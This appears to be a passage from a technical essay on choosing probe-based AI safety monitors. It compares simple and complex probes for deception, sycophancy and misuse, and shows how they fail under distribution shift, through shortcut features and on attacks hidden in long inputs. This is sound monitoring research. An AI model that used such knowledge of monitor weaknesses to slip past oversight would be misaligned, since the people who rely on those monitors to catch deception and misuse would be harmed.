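Marks and Tegmark introduced difference-of-means probes for truth in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) and concluded that they identify truth directions better than other linear methods. But according to Bajwa and Poesio, the probes were less accurate classifiers than logistic regression on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and about as accurate on models with 13 and 70 billion. Adding the probes' direction to a model's activations did change the model's true-or-false judgements more than adding other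 directions, even on inputs unlike the training data. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, but it doesn't show that the probe ranks examples correctly, which a monitor has to do.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared probe types on a random 80/20 split of true and false statements, so its test data weren't shifted. Logistic regression and another fitted linear classifier were the most accurate, and a neural network did worse. Difference of means reached reasonable accuracy.

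### When the simplest feature is the unreliable one

The two-feature model also shows how a simple monitor can be fragile. The core feature and the shortcut differ by the same amount between the classes, so a difference-of-means probe gives them equal weight. This makes it the monitor with w = 1, the most fragile of the three. Penalising squared weights doesn't help, because the penalty applies equally to both features and leaves their weights equal at any strength.

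Using fewer features doesn't solve the problem either. A monitor that uses only the core feature and a monitor that uses only the shortcut are equally simple, and both score 93.3% on familiar data. If the shortcut reverses, the core-feature monitor still scores 93.3%, but the shortcut monitor scores 6.7%.

Neural networks may learn only the shortcut even when a more accurate feature is available. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) counted a feature as simpler if the boundary separating the classes needed fewer straight pieces. They built a dataset with 50 features. One needed a boundary of only one piece but classified just 95% of examples correctly. Each of the other 49 could classify every example correctly but needed six pieces, because the two classes alternated in seven bands along it.

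The researchers trained networks of six sizes. For each size, they tried many combinations of four training settings and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. The networks scored 94.0% to 94.9% on ordinary test data, but accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers randomized the simple feature. When they removed that feature before training, networks of the same sizes reached 100%, so networks of these sizes could learn the complex features.

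In a second experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photo of a car or truck, and both halves indicated the class. Networks trained on these images reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, although a network trained on the photos alone scored 95.4%.

Choosing a different candidate could not have fixed either failure, because every candidate relied on the same feature. The experiments also show that a monitor's size is a poor guide to how simple a rule it has learned. In the first experiment, the largest networks relied on one threshold, as the smallest did.

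These datasets are artificial, and the simple feature was deliberately made unreliable. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because features are easier to define there. They define the bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. The same bias does no harm if the simplest predictive feature in a monitor's training data is the core feature.

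### Five probes and an early layer

Bajwa and Poesio used a simple rule to choose a layer for deception, high-stakes and sycophancy probes, and also ran tests on shifted data. For each behaviour, they scored a difference-of-means probe at each of the model's 32 layers by cross-validation, then took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC.

That rule chose layer 12 for deception, layer 20 for high stakes and layer 19 for sycophancy. For deception, layers 12 and 13 tied at 1.000, so the preference for earlier layers only decided between those two. Bajwa and Poesio compared the five probes on new data only at the chosen layers, so their results don't show whether a later layer would have transferred better. When von Klinski and colleagues tested lie detectors, a similar rule chose layer 4 for the standard deception probe, but layer 22 did much better on one of two shifted tests.

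The five probes' scores do allow a test of simplicity as a tie-breaker. Count difference of means as simpler than logistic regression, and ordinary logistic regression as simpler than the version with learned attention. With a tolerance of 0.01 on held-out AUROC, the results on new data are:

| Behaviour | Highest held-out score | Simplest within 0.01 | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.695 (average of three tied probes) | 0.679 | 0.722 |
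| High stakes | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0.879 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.777 | 0.792 |

The tie-breaker helped for one behaviour, hurt for another and made no difference for the third. Three behaviours on one language model are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Difference of means had a higher AUROC than logistic regression on new data for all three behaviours when both probes read only the last token, but a lower one for all three when both averaged over tokens. For deception, the best of the five probes also depended on how closely the new data resembled the training data. The new deception data combined two datasets. The averaging difference-of-means probe did best on the more similar dataset, with an AUROC of 0.992, while averaging logistic regression did best on the less similar one, with 0.706. All these comparisons slightly favour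 difference of means, because Bajwa and Poesio used it to choose the layers.

### The smallest setting near the top

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, used a form of the tie-breaking rule to configure a misuse monitor for diffusion language models. These models produce a reply by refining the whole text over several steps. A linear probe scores every step, and D²-Monitor counts the scores that are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. If there are too many, it passes the case to a larger probe.

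The researchers had to decide how many uncertain steps to allow. They found the setting with the highest validation F1, considered all settings that scored slightly lower, and chose the one that used the fewest parameters on average:

average parameters = linear probe + (share of cases passed on × larger probe)

They tested the monitor on familiar data and on two datasets it wasn't trained on. For the shifted tests, they chose the settings using labelled validation examples from the target dataset, so the results don't show that the rule works without target data. F1 also varied little across the settings. Choosing the smallest setting therefore saved computation with almost no loss in F1, but the choice could barely affect robustness.

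Their comparison of different monitors is more informative about simplicity. The table gives F1 averaged over safe and unsafe prompts. All the monitors were trained on WildGuardMix, and all the probes read the same 8-billion-parameter model:

| Monitor | Parameters | WildGuardMix (familiar) | ToxicChat (new) | OpenAI-Moderation (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of steps | 4,000 | 87.6 | 67.8 | 63.9 |
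| Neural network, average of steps | 1.05 million | 87.8 | 71.1 | 62.7 |
| Attention over steps | 1.59 million | 87.8 | 72.2 | 67.1 |
| Recurrent network | 2.57 million | 87.9 | 72.2 | 67.8 |
| D²-Monitor, attention version | Under 1 million | 89.3 | 75.3 | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard, fine-tuned | About 1 billion | 89.9 | 80.4 | 74.5 |

The first four monitors are within 0.3 points of one another on familiar data. Choosing the linear probe over the recurrent network, which has the highest held-out score of the four, would have lowered the score by 4.4 points on ToxicChat and 3.9 on OpenAI-Moderation. On a second language model, the top two monitors on familiar data were the neural network and the attention probe, which were 0.1 points apart. The neural network, the simpler of the two, did worse on both new datasets, by 2.3 and 3.3 points.

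Llama Guard and D²-Monitor are also close on familiar data, and again the larger one, Llama Guard, does better on new data. Its size may not be the reason, because Meta had already trained it as a safety classifier. Badly placed thresholds, which lower F1 but would not affect AUROC, may explain part of the other gaps. Even so, the smallest monitor in this pool was a poor choice for both shifts.

### Restricting a repair

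Limiting capacity can help when a developer corrects a classifier that already works for most groups. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) start with a trained classifier and examples it hasn't seen. They give more weight to examples when the classifier gave their true label a low probability. They then find the k directions along which the weighted activations vary most, and learn a correction restricted to those directions.

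This restricted correction had higher worst-group accuracy than retraining the whole final layer on all five datasets used to compare them. On Waterbirds, the restricted correction reached 90.1% and retraining reached 82.0%, compared with 69.1% without any correction. On chest X-rays, the figures were 75.3%, 56.4% and 41.7%, respectively.

The test groups also appeared in the training data, so the experiment covers neglected groups but not new sources. None of the classifiers was a safety monitor, though one labelled toxic comments. The researchers chose k by validation performance, so they didn't test a preference for the smallest k.

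In an experiment on artificial data, the researchers created several hidden groups, each of which needed its own direction. Worst-group accuracy recovered only when k was at least the number of groups. Using the k directions with the most overall variance didn't help at any value of k. The restriction worked because it kept the right directions, and variance alone was a poor way to find them, as it was with the principal components of deception probes.

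### Monitors with five logic gates

*GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) simplifies monitors the most. Its monitors are logical rules with at most five gates, such as "A or B, and not C", where each letter means that a particular sparse-autoencoder feature is active. Across 24 classification tasks, the rules used 3.8 features on average and were 80.5% accurate. A probe that could use 16,384 features was 81.7% accurate, and the best ordinary activation probe was 83.8% accurate.

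Spanioli and David chose each rule by its accuracy on 100 validation examples, then calculated how much better they would have done by choosing on the test set. The difference was 0 to 1.4 points across the kinds of small rule, 0.9 for the 16,384-feature probe and 0.2 for the best activation probe, so small rules weren't clearly easier to select. The test examples came from the same 24 tasks as the training data, so these figures measure the loss from using a small validation set, not how well any of the monitors would handle a shift.

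The rules are also less simple than they look. They can draw on every token at 42 layers, which gives about 2 million possible inputs. Specifying one input takes about 21 bits, so specifying four takes roughly 80. When the rules could read only the last token at one layer, as the 16,384-feature probe did, they scored 7.6 points lower than the probe.

The kind of task made a large difference. On 13 tasks that depend on what a text mentions, such as spam detection, the five-gate rules beat the 16,384-feature probe by an average of 2.6 points. On 11 tasks that depend on how statements relate to each other, such as whether one sentence follows from another, the rules trailed it by 5.6 points. Many deception cases, including the forged return label described earlier, are of the second type.

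Small rules have the advantage that people can read them, regardless of how they score. For example, one input to the spam rule is a feature described as responding to punctuation and capitalization. A developer who saw that could guess that spam with good grammar might get through, and test it. The descriptions are machine-generated and sometimes wrong, so a suspicious input is a reason to test the monitor but not enough to reject it.

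### When to let simplicity decide

When monitors have similar held-out accuracy, choosing the simpler one is most useful if the extra capacity of a more complex one would mainly be used to memorize training examples. This is more likely with few training examples or many wrong labels. In Sanyal and colleagues' satellite-image experiment, smaller models and stronger regularization helped prevent the memorization that made held-out accuracy misleading. Matched training pairs also strengthen the case for a simple probe, because they remove many of the easy shortcuts it might otherwise learn. The monitors being compared should use the same tokens and layers, because the effect of different inputs may otherwise be mistaken for an effect of complexity.

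Choosing a simpler monitor is risky when the task requires a capability it lacks. For example, Google DeepMind's averaging linear probe missed nearly all attacks hidden in long inputs. A monitor may also need more capacity than its performance on familiar data suggests if it must compare a claim with earlier evidence or handle several unrelated kinds of attack.

When monitors are tied, testing them on a few examples where a suspected shortcut fails can separate them more reliably than any measure of complexity. In the two-feature model, the monitor that uses only the core feature and the one that uses only the shortcut are equally simple and equally accurate on familiar data. On 20 examples from traffic where the shortcut reverses, the core-feature monitor would get about 19 right and the shortcut monitor about 1.
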